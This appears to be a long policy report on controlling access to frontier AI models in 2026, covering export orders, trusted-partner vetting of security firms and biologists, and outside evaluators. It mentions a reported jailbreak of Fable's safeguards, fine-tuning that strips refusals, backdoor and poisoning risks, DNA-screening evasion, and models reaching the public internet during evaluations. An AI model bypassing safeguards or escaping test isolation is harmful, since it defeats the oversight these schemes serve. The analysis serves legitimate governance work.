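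| Reasons | Given to those refused | Legal provisions and a general security concern, but no specific threat made public | None made public for individual customers |
| Deadline for officials | Stated in advance | None made public | None made public, though OpenAI expected a wide release within weeks |
| Appeal | To a different official, a tribunal or a court | Private talks between company and government, or a lawsuit | No public procedure |

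Tech Policy Press compared the executive order with US drug and vehicle approvals and with environmental permits. Those systems all involve some combination of published criteria, public consultation and records that courts or journalists can eventually examine. They can be slow, and a government that has just learned of a dangerous flaw can't spend months consulting the public. But an emergency explains the lack of published rules only for the first few days, and customers still couldn't read the rules in October.

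The providers' own schemes also fall short in giving reasons for refusals and allowing appeals, but a security firm that one provider turns down can try the other. A firm that the government leaves off its list may have no other way to get access to the leading American models, which is a good reason to expect a more formal process from a government than from a company.

The two arrangements have also started to merge, since Anthropic now reviews applications for its highest tier jointly with the US government.

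### The government's security case

Officials had reason to be concerned. Fable gave anyone with an account access to a model of the same class as Mythos, protected mainly by its safeguards. David Sacks, a Trump adviser and former White House AI chief, said that a trusted partner of both Anthropic and the government had shown how to bypass them. The partner was reportedly Amazon. According to Sacks, the administration asked Anthropic to fix the problem or withdraw the model, and turned to export controls only after the company refused.

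Amazon's involvement makes the warning more credible in one respect. Amazon is a major investor in Anthropic and supplies much of its computing power, so it had little to gain from exaggerating a fault in Anthropic's product.

An official also told Axios that the model had to stay locked down until the government had strengthened its own defences, which might take a few weeks. Locking a model down for everybody does not give defenders the head start that this familiar argument calls for, because they lose access too. The government's later decision to restore Mythos to selected defenders fitted its stated aim much better.

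Anthropic said that a tester had found a narrow jailbreak which exposed a few minor flaws. The government already knew of them, and other public models, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5, could find them too. Alex Stamos, a former security chief at Facebook who now works for an AI security company, reviewed an analysis of Amazon's research and found no risk that other public models didn't also pose. More than a hundred cybersecurity leaders made a similar point in an open letter. The think tank CEPA added that both the US and the UK had reviewed Fable before its release.

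Anthropic then trained a new filter, which it says blocks the technique from the Amazon report in more than 99 per cent of cases, according to The Free Press Journal. That figure covers only one technique, and a determined attacker will look for another. Anthropic also said that CAISI's researchers had tested both the new and old safeguards and found them "extraordinarily strong". If the old safeguards deserved that description, the case for the shutdown was weaker than officials thought. However, the public learned of CAISI's assessment through Anthropic, which had reason to quote the most flattering words.

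Politics makes the government's motive hard to judge. The Pentagon had labelled Anthropic a supply-chain risk earlier in the year, and the two were still in court. Defence Secretary Pete Hegseth celebrated the directive, and at first the government reportedly had no plans to apply similar controls to comparable models. Two weeks later it restricted GPT-5.6, so hostility to one company can't be the whole explanation. The government still treated the companies differently, making a request to OpenAI before its launch but issuing an order to Anthropic after customers had begun to rely on its product.

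On the public evidence, a brief pause while experts checked the jailbreak would have been defensible, but nineteen days without Fable is harder to justify. Nationality was a poor test of danger throughout, because it would have excluded a hospital's security team in Lyon but not a criminal in Ohio.

### The critics, and who employs them

The Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* argues that the administration's steps together amounted to licensing, though no single one did. OpenAI could hardly treat a request as optional after what had happened to Anthropic. The liberal think tank is most worried about favouritism. Under secret rules, the administration could name the Republican National Committee a trusted partner before an election and leave out the Democratic National Committee, or hold back one company's model while approving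 one from a competitor in which the president's family had invested. Nobody has shown that either happened, but outsiders would have difficulty finding out.

Adam Conner, who wrote the paper, also concedes that the action against Mythos may have been legitimate and that another administration might have done the same. He wrote the October article in Lawfare too, so the two pieces count as one critic.

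Dean Ball, who helped write the Trump administration's AI strategy, made a more practical complaint in Hyperdimensional's *What Should Be Done*. He argued that nobody, including the officials who gave approval, knew what a provider had to do to get it. CAISI's staff had reportedly been under a stop-work order for much of the crisis. Delay is expensive because a provider recovers much of the cost of training a model in the few months before competitors catch up. Ball also feared that if only a narrow group could use the best models, it would be people who already had a great deal of power.

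Ball had a job waiting at OpenAI, one of the companies whose sales the policy was delaying, and disclosed this in the essay. This is a reason for caution about the passages on lost revenue. But Ball accepted that the security concerns were serious and criticised people in the administration's circle who had mocked them. Ball also wrongly predicted that the government would refuse every request for general release until it had a safety standard. GPT-5.6 went on general sale in July, weeks before officials finished the framework. Approval without a known standard is better for the provider, but it doesn't make the government's decisions easier for anyone else to predict.

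Louise Marie Hurel of RUSI, a British defence think tank, objected to the term "trusted partner" in *Gatekeeping the Frontier*. The term looks like a level of access but doesn't specify what the partner can do with the model, so Hurel considers it a political label used in place of a technical one. She doesn't dispute that governments may need to inspect models. The EU's AI Office can also demand access, but its powers are set out in a published law, whereas the American threshold is classified.

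Hurel also thinks that secrecy makes providers easier to pressure. A company that negotiates alone has little to cite when officials ask for more, while with a published standard it could at least see what its competitors had accepted. RUSI has a stake in this remedy because it runs a task force that develops such standards, though that is different from being employed by a provider.

### Remedies

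The Atlantic Council's proposals are the most detailed. The Commerce Department would publish which capabilities trigger a review, how severe a flaw must be to justify a restriction, how much notice a company can expect and how it can appeal. CAISI would assess the model, and the export-control office could act only on CAISI's written finding. The finding would go to the relevant committees of Congress within 48 hours, and an emergency order would lapse after 30 days unless the government produced new evidence.

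The Center for American Progress wants Congress to create a clear, temporary power to restrict a model, with compulsory disclosure, court review and possibly a congressional vote to overturn the decision. Ball would rely more on private auditors, licensed by the government, to check whether providers follow their own safety policies. He is affiliated with Fathom, which promotes this idea. The auditors would bring in scarce expertise, but at first they would be holding companies to rules the companies had written themselves.

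Judicial review is useful mainly as a deterrent and against long-lasting restrictions. The June directive lasted 19 days and the GPT-5.6 preview 13, which left little time for a court to hear evidence, some of it classified. Automatic expiry would have protected users sooner if the period had been shorter than 30 days. Under the Atlantic Council's 30-day limit, the Fable order could have run in full without being renewed.

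These proposals also do more for providers than for customers. If Anthropic can appeal against an order, its users may get their model back, but a water company that officials have left off a list needs to know what a trusted partner is, where to apply and why it was turned down. A policy fellow at the Federation of American Scientists is working on published criteria for trusted partners, which would be a start (*From 3,700 Applicants We Announce the 2026 AI Safety Fellows*). The government could also keep its detailed tests classified and publish a simple screen that shows people whether the rules apply to them, as Tech Policy Press suggests for models.

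### Allied users

*Sovereign by necessity?* (Woodward and Rogoyski, 2026) reports that businesses and government users in allied countries lost the models because of the directive, without warning and without any remedy under their contracts. Some firms had built the models into their daily work and had to stop in the middle of a task. The first letter made no exception for allies. The partial release of 26 June didn't help most of them, because Mythos 5 went back only to approved American institutions and certain trusted partners. President Emmanuel Macron of France warned that European governments couldn't build on models that somebody might switch off overnight.

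Anthropic expanded Project Glasswing abroad on the day Trump signed the executive order. However carefully it vetted the new members, it couldn't promise them that the US government would let them keep access to its next model.

Christakis argues in *The Anthropic episode* that the order was not a deliberate "kill switch" against Europe. The facts support him, since Americans lost access at the same time and the government's dispute was with Anthropic. But for a hospital that relies on a model to investigate an intrusion, an accidental cutoff is as harmful as a deliberate one.

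The argument for guaranteeing access to allied defenders is that attackers will still have capable models if that access is cut off. Woodward and Rogoyski cite British and American tests of Kimi K3, a Chinese open-weight model released in July. In a simulated 32-step attack on a corporate network, it reached step 17 on average, compared with 28.5 for the leading American models. It completed the whole attack in one of ten attempts, compared with six or seven for the strongest closed models. An export order can cut off a defender in Warsaw from the better models while the attacker keeps using Kimi. The defender can also download Kimi, and should probably keep a copy as insurance, but it is weaker than the models the order would block.

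They therefore put negotiated access guarantees first in a list of measures for countries without a leading AI company, alongside open-weight models, regional cooperation and better basic security, but they don't want allies to rely on a guarantee alone. The US deliberately degraded the civilian GPS signal for years, and after it stopped in 2000 it kept the ability to deny the service in a crisis. Despite decades of alliance with Washington, Europe paid for its own satellite system, Galileo, because no assurance was ever fully credible. A promise about AI may be even weaker, because the models belong to private firms that must obey their home government.

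The immediate harm is also easy to overstate, since most successful intrusions still exploit basic failings, such as weak passwords, that a ministry can fix without Mythos. But the argument for a guarantee grows stronger as models improve and defenders come to use them routinely.

A useful guarantee would have to be narrow enough for the US to honour in an emergency. It might cover named organisations, such as national cybersecurity agencies and power grid operators, that the provider had already vetted and could keep connected while it cut off the general public. That would require verified accounts before the crisis, which Anthropic lacked for most of its users on 12 June.

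## Biology: vetting scientists before they use powerful models

AI models can help scientists design proteins, analyse genomes and plan experiments, but some of that help would also be useful to someone trying to make a biological weapon. OpenAI and Anthropic therefore restrict their strongest biology services to vetted users, as they do with hacking tools. Providers have to rely more on vetting in biology than in hacking because they can learn less from the request itself.

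### Why filters struggle with biology

Proteins are harder to test than code, which a security team can run on an isolated machine. A protein is a chain of amino acids, written as a string of letters, and its effect on the body depends on how the chain folds and what it binds to. *Know your scientist* (Feldman, Feldman and Anton, 2026) considers the tools a provider might use to judge such a string and finds them all inadequate. Users can get round keyword filters. A homology search, which looks for similarity to known pathogens, misses designs that don't resemble any. Records of what sequences do are incomplete, and nobody can reliably predict whether an unfamiliar sequence would be toxic or cause disease.

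AI makes homology searches, the similarity checks that DNA suppliers run on orders, less reliable. According to *Compounding asymmetries in nucleic acid synthesis screening*, machine learning can redesign a protein so that it keeps its function but escapes these checks. Major suppliers have updated their methods, but detection remains uneven when a customer splits a redesigned sequence into fragments.

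Prediction is getting better too. OpenAI's *Introducing GPT‑Rosalind for life sciences research* (2026) reports that the best of ten attempts by the company's biology model ranked above the 95th percentile of human experts at predicting the function of unpublished RNA sequences. That was a narrow task, though, and a provider would need to know whether any given design could hurt someone.

As in security work, legitimate users and attackers can ask the same questions in plain English. A vaccine researcher and an attacker might both ask how a flu virus evades antibodies. *Access Controls Will Solve the Dual-Use Dilemma* (2025) therefore recommends relying on context that is hard to fake, such as an institutional affiliation or a government certificate.

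Anthropic's experience suggests that better filters solve part of the problem. On 7 August 2026 it retrained the biology safeguards on Fable 5, and Park, writing for the news site Forkast, reports that they now divert roughly 85 per cent fewer harmless questions. But Anthropic's *Expanding support for scientists*, published later that month, confirmed that Fable would still block professional biology and drug development. Anthropic evidently didn't trust a filter to tell which professional questions were harmless.

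### Vouching for scientists

Feldman and colleagues want providers to vet users as well as check whether outputs look dangerous, an idea they borrow from anti-money-laundering rules for banks. Their scheme covers biological design tools (specialised programs that predict or generate molecules) that run on servers controlled by the tool's maker or a trusted third party. Its three "tiers" are layers of checking that all apply to the same user, unlike OpenAI's Blue and Red, which are levels of permit.

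In Tier I, a researcher applies through their own institution, such as a university, hospital research centre or drug company. The institution vouches for the researcher's identity and role, and confirms that the proposed use is legitimate and that the researcher is not on government exclusion lists, such as the US lists of sanctioned people and terrorist organisations. The provider decides which institutions to trust. It might look for a biosafety committee, federal funding that comes with oversight, or a good compliance record, and it would require more for a model that can design whole genomes than for a small protein model.

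In Tier II, the provider checks each design with homology searches and functional annotation (labelling sequences by what they probably do). If a design looks dangerous and the user's declared purpose doesn't explain it, the provider can freeze the output while a person reviews it. A researcher developing a flu vaccine will naturally generate sequences that resemble viral proteins, and could carry on after a review. The same sequences from someone who claimed to be studying mitochondrial genomes would lead to a more serious inquiry.

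In Tier III, the provider monitors each user over time for repeated flags, unexpected access patterns or drift from the stated research. Once enough of these signals accumulate, a person decides whether to suspend the user.

This division of labour makes sense because a university knows its staff but sees little of what they do with a model, while the provider sees every request but knows little about who is making it. Tier II relies on the same screening tools that Feldman and colleagues consider inadequate. The tools are more useful here because a flag only has to start an inquiry, and the reviewer can compare the flagged request with the declared purpose. However, if the tools fail to flag a new kind of threat, there will be no inquiry.

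The main penalty is loss of access. An institution that repeatedly vouches for problem users could lose access for everyone there, and providers would share a list of those they had removed so that offenders couldn't move to a competitor.

*A Framework for Managed Access to Biological AI Tools* (2026), from the Nuclear Threat Initiative's biosecurity programme, matches checks to risk more explicitly. It bases requirements on both the danger of the tool and the type of access, and tries to balance security against fair access. Users may need no checks at the lowest of its four risk levels, but at the highest they may have to document a particular project and show institutional oversight. This approach would spare many users of low-risk tools from needing someone to vouch for them.

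Providers would still have to decide which tools are risky. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026) points out that AI companies and policymakers haven't agreed on clear boundaries around the most dangerous capabilities, so two providers could reasonably ask the same university for different evidence.

### Two versions and little evidence

In the February 2026 preprint of *Know Your Scientist*, Feldman and colleagues wrote that their framework "shifts governance from content inspection to user verification and monitoring". In the April journal version, they presented verification as a supplement to content checks, which fits the design better because Tier II is a content check.

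They also made the scheme more practical. Start-ups without a biosafety office could either find an established institution to sponsor them or pay a third party to vet them. Where possible, the researcher's institution and the provider would assess repeated flags together, because deciding whether an output fits a research programme can take a lot of expertise. Shared exclusion lists would use only objective categories, such as confirmed misrepresentation, to limit the harm that one provider's opinion could do to someone.

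Neither version reports a trial. Feldman and colleagues base their argument on banking and existing laboratory oversight. They expect little inconvenience for researchers because a single request to the institution would usually be enough. That may be true at a large university with a compliance office, but nobody has measured it. Feldman and colleagues leave review times and appeals to whoever runs the scheme.

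The closest thing to a test comes from companies that sell synthetic DNA, where some customer checks are already common. *Compounding asymmetries in nucleic acid synthesis screening* describes how a fictitious organisation with no laboratory ordered DNA from 38 suppliers. Thirty-six shipped fragments sufficient to reconstruct the genome of the 1918 flu virus, including 12 of the 13 suppliers that belonged to the industry's screening consortium. Either recognising the fragments or looking properly into the customer could have stopped an order. The result is a warning about how companies check customers in practice. It also supports Tier I, because an invented organisation would struggle to get onto a short list of trusted institutions.

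### GPT-Rosalind

OpenAI released GPT-Rosalind, a model built for biology and drug discovery, on 16 April 2026. At first only qualified Enterprise customers in the United States could use it. OpenAI's *Request access*, the application form from this preview period, set three conditions for the applying organisation. It had to be doing legitimate research with a clear public benefit. It needed procedures for reporting misconduct, controls against misuse by its own staff, and a named person accountable for safety. It also had to limit access to people with an approved need and withdraw it promptly when the need ended. The person who submitted the form then had to pass a government ID check.

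These conditions resemble Tier I because OpenAI relies on the organisation to control its own researchers. But OpenAI also reviews each organisation's research and intended use, whereas Feldman and colleagues would mostly let the institution assess individual projects.

On 11 September OpenAI opened the programme to eligible organisations worldwide. OpenAI's *GPT-Rosalind for life sciences research* describes the two current tiers. The Discovery tier uses the older Rosalind 5.5 model for everyday work such as reviewing literature, analysing data and planning experiments. The Research tier is for frontier biology and requires a further review. Only a limited set of organisations in the Research tier can use the newest model, GPT-6 Rosalind Research.

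Any verified member of an organisation who has authority to represent it can apply by describing the research and the intended use. After OpenAI's review, an owner or administrator has to accept the terms and authorise activation. As with an ordinary Daybreak permit, the organisation then has to turn on access for its approved users, may use the model only for internal work, and doesn't automatically get zero data retention.

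Laboratories at US universities without an Enterprise agreement can apply through a separate academic plan. The principal investigator, who runs the lab, must apply, and approval covers only that lab. The plan doesn't include the API. OpenAI also offers free API use for defensive projects, such as disease surveillance, through its *Rosalind Biodefense Program*. An independent security researcher can apply for a Blue permit as an individual, but OpenAI grants access to GPT-Rosalind through organisations and labs.

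OpenAI has a different permit for organisations that want to use its general models for biology. The terms in *Request Trusted Access for Biology Research* limit the holder to the uses in its approved application, which can include vaccine development and supervised teaching. The holder must name a person to watch for insider threats and oversee use of the permit, and must report any suspected misuse within 24 hours. OpenAI can suspend access at its sole discretion, without a refund.

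If someone misuses the access in breach of the terms, the holder must also cover OpenAI's resulting liabilities to third parties. Government bodies are exempt if the law forbids them to agree to this. The liability gives institutions a financial reason to vet people carefully, in addition to the risk of losing access and reputation that Feldman and colleagues rely on. It could also discourage small institutes from applying.

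### Anthropic's programme

Anthropic has been slower to open its best models to biologists. In August 2026 it limited researchers in biology and chemistry to its less capable Opus models. It said it was working with the US government on a programme that would let life scientists use Mythos-class models, and it had enrolled the first participants. Its usage policy now lists a Life Sciences Verification Program next to the cyber one, and Anthropic's *Made with Fable 5.1* describes Mythos 5.1 as having safeguards designed for both fields.

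The August announcement didn't explain who would qualify, so biologists had to wait for more details. Penetration-testing firms, by contrast, can look up which accreditations Anthropic accepts.

Anthropic already uses a simple form of vouching to grant discounted subscriptions. It verifies a principal investigator at an academic or nonprofit institution, who can then add the other researchers in the lab. This is adequate for a discount, since the worst likely abuse is someone getting a discount they shouldn't. Access to a model that could help design a pathogen should require checks on the added researchers too.

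Feldman and colleagues list AlphaFold Server, Google DeepMind's hosted service for predicting protein structures, among the tools whose terms of service could introduce institutional vouching.

### What laboratories already do

The United States controls physical samples of dangerous pathogens and toxins through a permit system, the Federal Select Agent Program. The law specifies which agents are controlled and who may not have access to them. A laboratory that wants to work with one must register, appoint a responsible official and control access on site. Its researchers undergo a security risk assessment through the Department of Justice. Officials inspect laboratories, and a laboratory can generally transfer a controlled agent only to another registered laboratory.

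Feldman and colleagues cite the programme as a precedent for relying on institutions. In the preprint they wrote that institutions had primary responsibility for vetting, but in the journal version they wrote that the government does the security vetting and institutions handle monitoring, local oversight and day-to-day control of access. The correction weakens the precedent, because universities can check names against published sanctions lists but presumably can't see all the records the Justice Department can consult.

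They suggest federal vetting of individuals for the riskiest models, perhaps by part of the Department of Energy or the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention. Institutions would remain the primary evaluators, and the government would provide a second review. They think this would be the most rigorous option but the hardest to set up, because it would need its own funding and staff.

Requirements to register and to name a responsible official are easy to apply to software, and OpenAI already requires something like both. Government checks on individuals could carry over too, if the government were willing to check people who work only at a computer.

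The controls on physical material are harder to copy for AI models. An inspector can check a freezer for a vial, and sending the vial elsewhere creates a record. But a researcher can email a protein design to anyone, and the provider can't get it back by cancelling the permit. A rule on transfers would therefore make more sense for a model's weights than for its outputs. The select agent rules also depend on a list of known dangerous pathogens and toxins, while a design tool can produce something that isn't on any list.

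Inspection may work better for software, because a provider can examine every request as it arrives and cut off a user immediately. A design is harmless until someone makes it, so DNA suppliers have a second chance to stop an attack. Feldman and colleagues want controls at both stages, because a user could share a dangerous design or have it made abroad.

### A separate biology model

A provider could also keep dangerous knowledge out of its ordinary model. *Managing catastrophic misuse without robust AIs*, a proposal on the Alignment Forum (a discussion site for AI safety researchers), suggests removing biology, especially synthetic biology and virology, from the training data, then testing whether the resulting model is weak at biology. For users who need more biology knowledge, the provider would train a copy of the model on the excluded data and offer it through a separate API endpoint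 (an address to which software sends requests). Users would have to pass know-your-customer checks to access it.

The advantage is that an attacker would gain very little by jailbreaking the ordinary model. Fable 5 is less secure against this because it is the same underlying model as Mythos 5 and relies on safeguards to restrict what users can get from it. GPT-Rosalind is a separate model behind a permit, but OpenAI's general models can also do biology, so OpenAI has a permit for those too.

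The proposal assumes that an attacker would need at least hundreds of requests, and possibly thousands. This gives the provider many chances to notice. For example, if monitoring caught just 1 per cent of harmful requests, and each had an independent chance of being caught, an attacker who made 300 would escape with a probability of

0.99³⁰⁰ ≈ 0.05

or about 5 per cent. In practice the chances wouldn't be independent. If an attacker has a convincing cover story, monitoring that misses the first request will probably miss the others too.

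Ordinary users, such as a nurse or a school pupil with a question about viruses, would get a worse answer or have to pass an identity check. Dorn, a commenter on the Alignment Forum, objected to this sort of system because a biology student who works on vaccines might accidentally trigger the bioterrorism safeguards, receive a temporary ban, and switch to a competitor with weaker safeguards. A human review before any suspension, as in Tier III, would prevent some of these mistakes, but a provider with many student customers would need many reviewers who understand virology.

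### Trusted insiders

Vouching is least useful against a scientist with a real job and a bad motive. In September 2026, Anthropic said it had found its systems being used in ways that could have contributed to biological weapons development. Engadget's *Anthropic has set up a bio research lab for physical experiments* reports that Anthropic had flagged and stopped multiple scientists. Business Standard's *Anthropic quietly sets up biology lab*, which carries a Reuters report, is more cautious about what the systems could have been used for and says the finding met some scepticism. Neither report establishes whether these people held permits or what they intended. Monitoring caught them, but if they were working scientists, many could probably have found an institution to vouch for them.

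Feldman and colleagues accept that no access control fully solves this problem. Their preprint admitted that slow, careful misuse would be hard to detect even with Tier III. The journal version omits this and emphasises that a careful insider would risk their reputation and access. The preprint is more convincing, because those penalties worry only researchers who expect to be caught, and someone planning a mass killing may not care about their career.

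The threat of losing access for a whole institution gives a university a reason to check its staff, but it could also lead the university to keep quiet about a researcher who is acting suspiciously if hundreds of others depend on the same model. OpenAI's 24-hour reporting rule helps only if the institution obeys it. A provider could reduce the temptation to hide problems by promising not to punish institutions that report them promptly.

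OpenAI monitors Discovery more strictly than Research, although Research holders get the stronger models. This is reasonable if the extra review makes Research organisations less likely to misuse the models. But the review focuses on the organisation, and an insider at an excellent organisation would face less monitoring while using a more capable model.

A hostile state could set up a front institution. Feldman and colleagues concede that their scheme wouldn't reliably stop this, and say its main value is deterring lone actors. They add that banks have found ways to detect well-resourced criminals behind complicated ownership structures. A provider would need investigators who can do the same, or a government willing to share what it knows.

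### Scientists without an institution

Feldman and colleagues think few scientists without a recognised institution need these tools, because most designs have no practical effect until somebody tests them in a laboratory, which usually requires an institution or a formal collaboration. An institution could sponsor the independent researchers who do need them and take responsibility for their work.

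*DIY biology*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, challenges the assumption about laboratories by estimating that someone could set up a plausible home laboratory for as little as $16,000. The post withholds the method for safety reasons, so readers can't check the figure. If it is roughly right, Tier I would exclude a larger number of capable amateurs than Feldman and colleagues suppose. The case for vetting would also be stronger, because an unaffiliated attacker would be closer to being able to use a design.

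Sponsorship helps people who already know somebody at a university. Feldman and colleagues would treat an institution's refusal to sponsor someone as a possible sign of risk. That seems unfair, since the institution may just not want the paperwork or the liability. Paid vetting firms would be easier for a start-up to approach, but they would earn their fees from the applicants they judge, as would the competing issuers of the proposed AI driver's licence.

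Researchers in poorer countries could also struggle to get access if providers look for US federal funding or an American-style biosafety committee. OpenAI's academic plan is already limited to US universities, although institutions elsewhere can apply under a commercial agreement. NTI's approach would help with low-risk work, since providing a tool through an API can widen access while keeping some oversight. For riskier tools, a provider could accept a foreign regulator's approval of a laboratory or pay for an independent assessment, so that competent laboratories in these countries could qualify without a US sponsor.

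## University researchers and outside evaluators

Many university researchers and outside evaluators want to study the model itself, including how it behaves without its safeguards and what its provider has missed, whereas security testers and biologists want it to help with their work. An evaluator may have to support the claim that a model can't do something dangerous. A few failed attempts are poor evidence for that, whereas a penetration tester can prove that a system is weak with one working exploit.

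### What it takes to test a model

When a model refuses a dangerous request, the evaluator doesn't learn whether it could have complied. *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) therefore recommends that providers offer evaluators a "helpful-only" version, which hasn't been trained to refuse. Seeing the model's raw reasoning can also help evaluators distinguish a refusal or a half-hearted attempt from a real lack of ability. Fine-tuning can bring out abilities that ordinary prompts miss, so it gives a better idea of the most an attacker could get from the model.

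Access to internals can also make the statistics more reliable. Suppose a model gives a particular dangerous answer once in 1,000 attempts. An evaluator who asks 100 times has a chance of

0.999¹⁰⁰ ≈ 0.90

or about 90 per cent, of never seeing it. With log-probabilities, which record how likely the model was to produce each fragment of text, the evaluator can calculate the chance of that answer directly. Evaluators who can see the activity inside the network can also look for signs of dishonesty that don't appear in the answers.

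Researchers need a model version that stays the same so that others can repeat their experiments, whereas security testers usually welcome upgrades. Evaluators also need time. The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI treats 20 business days as the minimum for most evaluations, but outside evaluators had only about a week with Claude Sonnet 4.5 in 2025. With so little time, evaluators mostly rely on existing tests and can't design new ones for the model.

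Finally, evaluators need to be free to publish unwelcome findings. Unlike a penetration tester, who can do a good job by reporting privately to the client, an evaluator who can report only to the provider does little to help the governments and customers who have to decide whether to trust the model.

Charnock and colleagues acknowledge that a malicious evaluator could use a helpful-only model to attack somebody, and that evaluators who work for several companies might carry secrets from one company to another. They think providers can manage these risks with measures that other industries already use, such as temporary accounts and supervised reading rooms.

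### The authorization gap

A university researcher who wins access to a model may still need the university's permission to use it. Lavinda (2026), in *After the Award*, calls the distance between access and permission the "authorization gap".

Lavinda, a chemist at Yeshiva University, screened 15 programmes that offer academics AI models or computing, based on their public pages as of 19 September 2026. Three had passed their deadlines and two offered cloud credits without mentioning AI, which left ten to analyse. Six of those came from OpenAI or Anthropic. Two model-assisted passes, each done without access to the other's results, then coded each programme's terms against a fixed set of questions.

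Nine of the ten programmes stated who could apply. Six didn't say how long access would last, and seven reported no measure of whether recipients used their access or what they achieved with it. Lavinda had expected to find many hidden demands on the applicant's institution, but both passes found only three. In eight or nine programmes, depending on the pass, the public terms didn't establish that a recipient could start the intended work after the award without further action by the institution. That count includes unclear cases, so the number of programmes that left researchers unable to start may be lower.

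Lavinda also traced one award of 25 seats at an unnamed US university. University policy required staff to contact the IT department before acquiring any AI product, even a free one. Lavinda, who led the research team, asked whether supervised students could use the seats with public or unrestricted data. The system created a ticket, but nobody had sent a substantive reply after 18 days or by publication. The team still didn't know whether it could go ahead, even though the provider could count the seats as awarded and the university could count the request as received.

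The findings about duration are solid, because the two passes agreed on every programme. They agreed on only five of the ten when judging whether a recipient could start work, giving a Cohen's kappa of 0.275 (1 is perfect agreement and 0 is what chance would produce). Both passes relied on AI models to read the documents, so they could have made the same mistake even where they agreed. The university case shows that the gap can occur, but not how often. Lavinda chose the case and was personally involved in it.

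Most of the ten programmes provide credits or seats rather than privileged access. The clearest permit scheme among them is Anthropic's Life Sciences Verification Program. By September, it had published permit lengths of one year for standard access and about six months for high-risk access. If the permit period starts at the award, an 18-day wait would use up about a tenth of a high-risk permit.

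Lavinda wants programmes to report how many recipients use their access, how long they take to start and whether they still use it after, say, 90 days. Universities would publish who decides on access, what evidence they need, how soon they will reply and how to appeal. These measures require few resources, and the University of Maryland already publicly documents the ways to get access to Claude there.

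### Matching safeguards to access

Providers have reason to be careful with evaluators, given the reported breach of Mythos through one of Anthropic's evaluation contractors. Hurel, Glantz and Cuthbert (2026), in *Developing a Framework for Secure Third-Party Access to Frontier AI*, offer a matrix for judging such risks. They developed the matrix for RUSI through workshops and consultations involving 39 experts, with support from Google, itself a provider.

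The matrix sets eight kinds of access, from sending prompts to using the provider's computing infrastructure, against eight risks. A high rating means that an attack would be much harder without that access. Medium means that the access helps noticeably, and low that it contributes only indirectly. The riskiest row is permission to change a model's internals, which includes fine-tuning:

| Risk | Rating | What could go wrong | Proposed safeguards |
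|---|---|---|---|
| Model theft | Medium | Someone copies the weights with the safety training removed | Secure environments that block exports, session logs |
| Model manipulation | High | Someone poisons the training or inserts a hidden backdoor | None listed separately |
| Jailbreak | High | Fine-tuning removes the model's refusals | Isolated fine-tuning, time-limited access |
| Weaponisation | High | Someone uses a backdoor to trigger harmful behaviour | Vetting, access limited by clearance or task |
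| Accidental exposure | Medium | An experiment produces unexpected behaviour or abilities | Secure handling, training, protocols for surprises |
| Stolen credentials | Medium | An intruder uses an evaluator's login to gain wider privileges | Hardware security keys, checks on the evaluator's own security |
| Lingering access | High | Someone keeps changing the model after the evaluation ends | Credentials that expire automatically |

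The eighth risk, that someone learns enough to build a similar model, has no rating in this row.

A provider could use the table to decide what to require before it lets a university fine-tune a model. But the relevant row is too broad to use for deciding whether to allow fine-tuning at all. An evaluator who fine-tunes an isolated copy can't plant a backdoor in the model that customers use, whereas someone who can edit the original might. The ratings are expert judgements, which Hurel and colleagues describe as indicative.

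They also propose contract terms that would require evaluators to tell the provider about dangerous capabilities within a set number of hours and would protect good-faith researchers from liability. The provider could then fix the problem, and researchers would have less reason to fear a lawsuit.

The matrix covers what people might do with access, but not what the model might do during a test. OpenAI has disclosed incidents in which its models reached the public internet during outside evaluations with reduced safeguards. The UK's AI Security Institute had deliberately enabled internet access and turned off the cyber filters to measure what the models could do, while the security firm Irregular had intended its tests to be isolated. Even an honest evaluator with good passwords can cause an accident, so a permit for models without safeguards should also set conditions for the test environment.

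### Evaluators inside the companies

In September 2026 Anthropic and OpenAI promised to let outside evaluators work inside their companies with access like an employee's. Anthropic has come closer to doing so, announcing on 15 October that it had started giving such access to a team from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates advanced models. NDTV's *Anthropic Grants Outside Evaluator METR Employee-Level Access In AI Safety Push*, which carries a Reuters report, says six METR employees have office space, company hardware and roughly the same access to internal systems as Anthropic's own risk assessors. They can't see customer data, legally privileged information or the model's architecture. Clubic's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s’installent chez Anthropic* adds that the team can't share its work even with METR colleagues who collaborate with Anthropic on other projects.

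Anthropic gives other evaluators less access. SecureBio, a biosecurity nonprofit, is in the lowest of three planned tiers, where evaluators carry out narrow investigations and need approval to publish. It is reviewing the chemical and biological weapons chapter of Anthropic's August risk report. Evaluators in the middle tier would receive more information and could publish without approval.

OpenAI announced its first four embedded assessors on 16 November. Apollo Research is sending six people for four months to investigate whether models try to undermine human control. Transluce has six weeks from early December to review OpenAI's tests for problems such as deception. According to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*, METR will assess alignment and monitoring, focusing on OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run (training in which a model learns from rewards). Goodfire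 will analyse models during training, mainly for OpenAI's own researchers, but will also publish findings.

These are serious projects, but they fall short of what OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* states that its access is not comparable to an employee's. Sydney Von Arx, founder of the AI safety group Nightingale, told NPR that only two of the four assessors seemed to be allowed to talk to employees, and that none could read the company's internal Slack messages. Apollo has to involve OpenAI before a substantive conversation with any employee who isn't on an approved list (Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026)), so an employee who wanted to report something embarrassing would probably hesitate.

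OpenAI replied that no standards exist for embedded evaluations, that assessors can ask to speak to other employees, and that it expects to deepen the relationships. Time may matter as much as access. Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) notes that the outside researchers who investigated the Hugging Face break-in had six days on site and so much material that they delegated much of the analysis to AI agents, whose judgement they considered significantly worse than a human researcher's. The magazine's parent company has sued OpenAI, but this criticism rests on the researchers' own account. With four months, Apollo should be able to check much more by hand.

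### Who can cut or delay the findings

Reuters reported in October that both companies had sought significant control over what evaluators could publish, because they feared leaks of trade secrets. The resulting terms vary:

| | METR at Anthropic | Apollo at OpenAI | Transluce at OpenAI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Redactions | Anthropic can require them in narrow categories fixed in advance | OpenAI can request them for confidential information, including evidence, but not just because a finding is unfavourable | OpenAI can request them for intellectual property and other non-public information |
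| Other limits on publication | No veto over findings on risks, incidents and practices | Nothing learned from staff conversations unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo establishes it independently | No results about models that OpenAI uses only internally |
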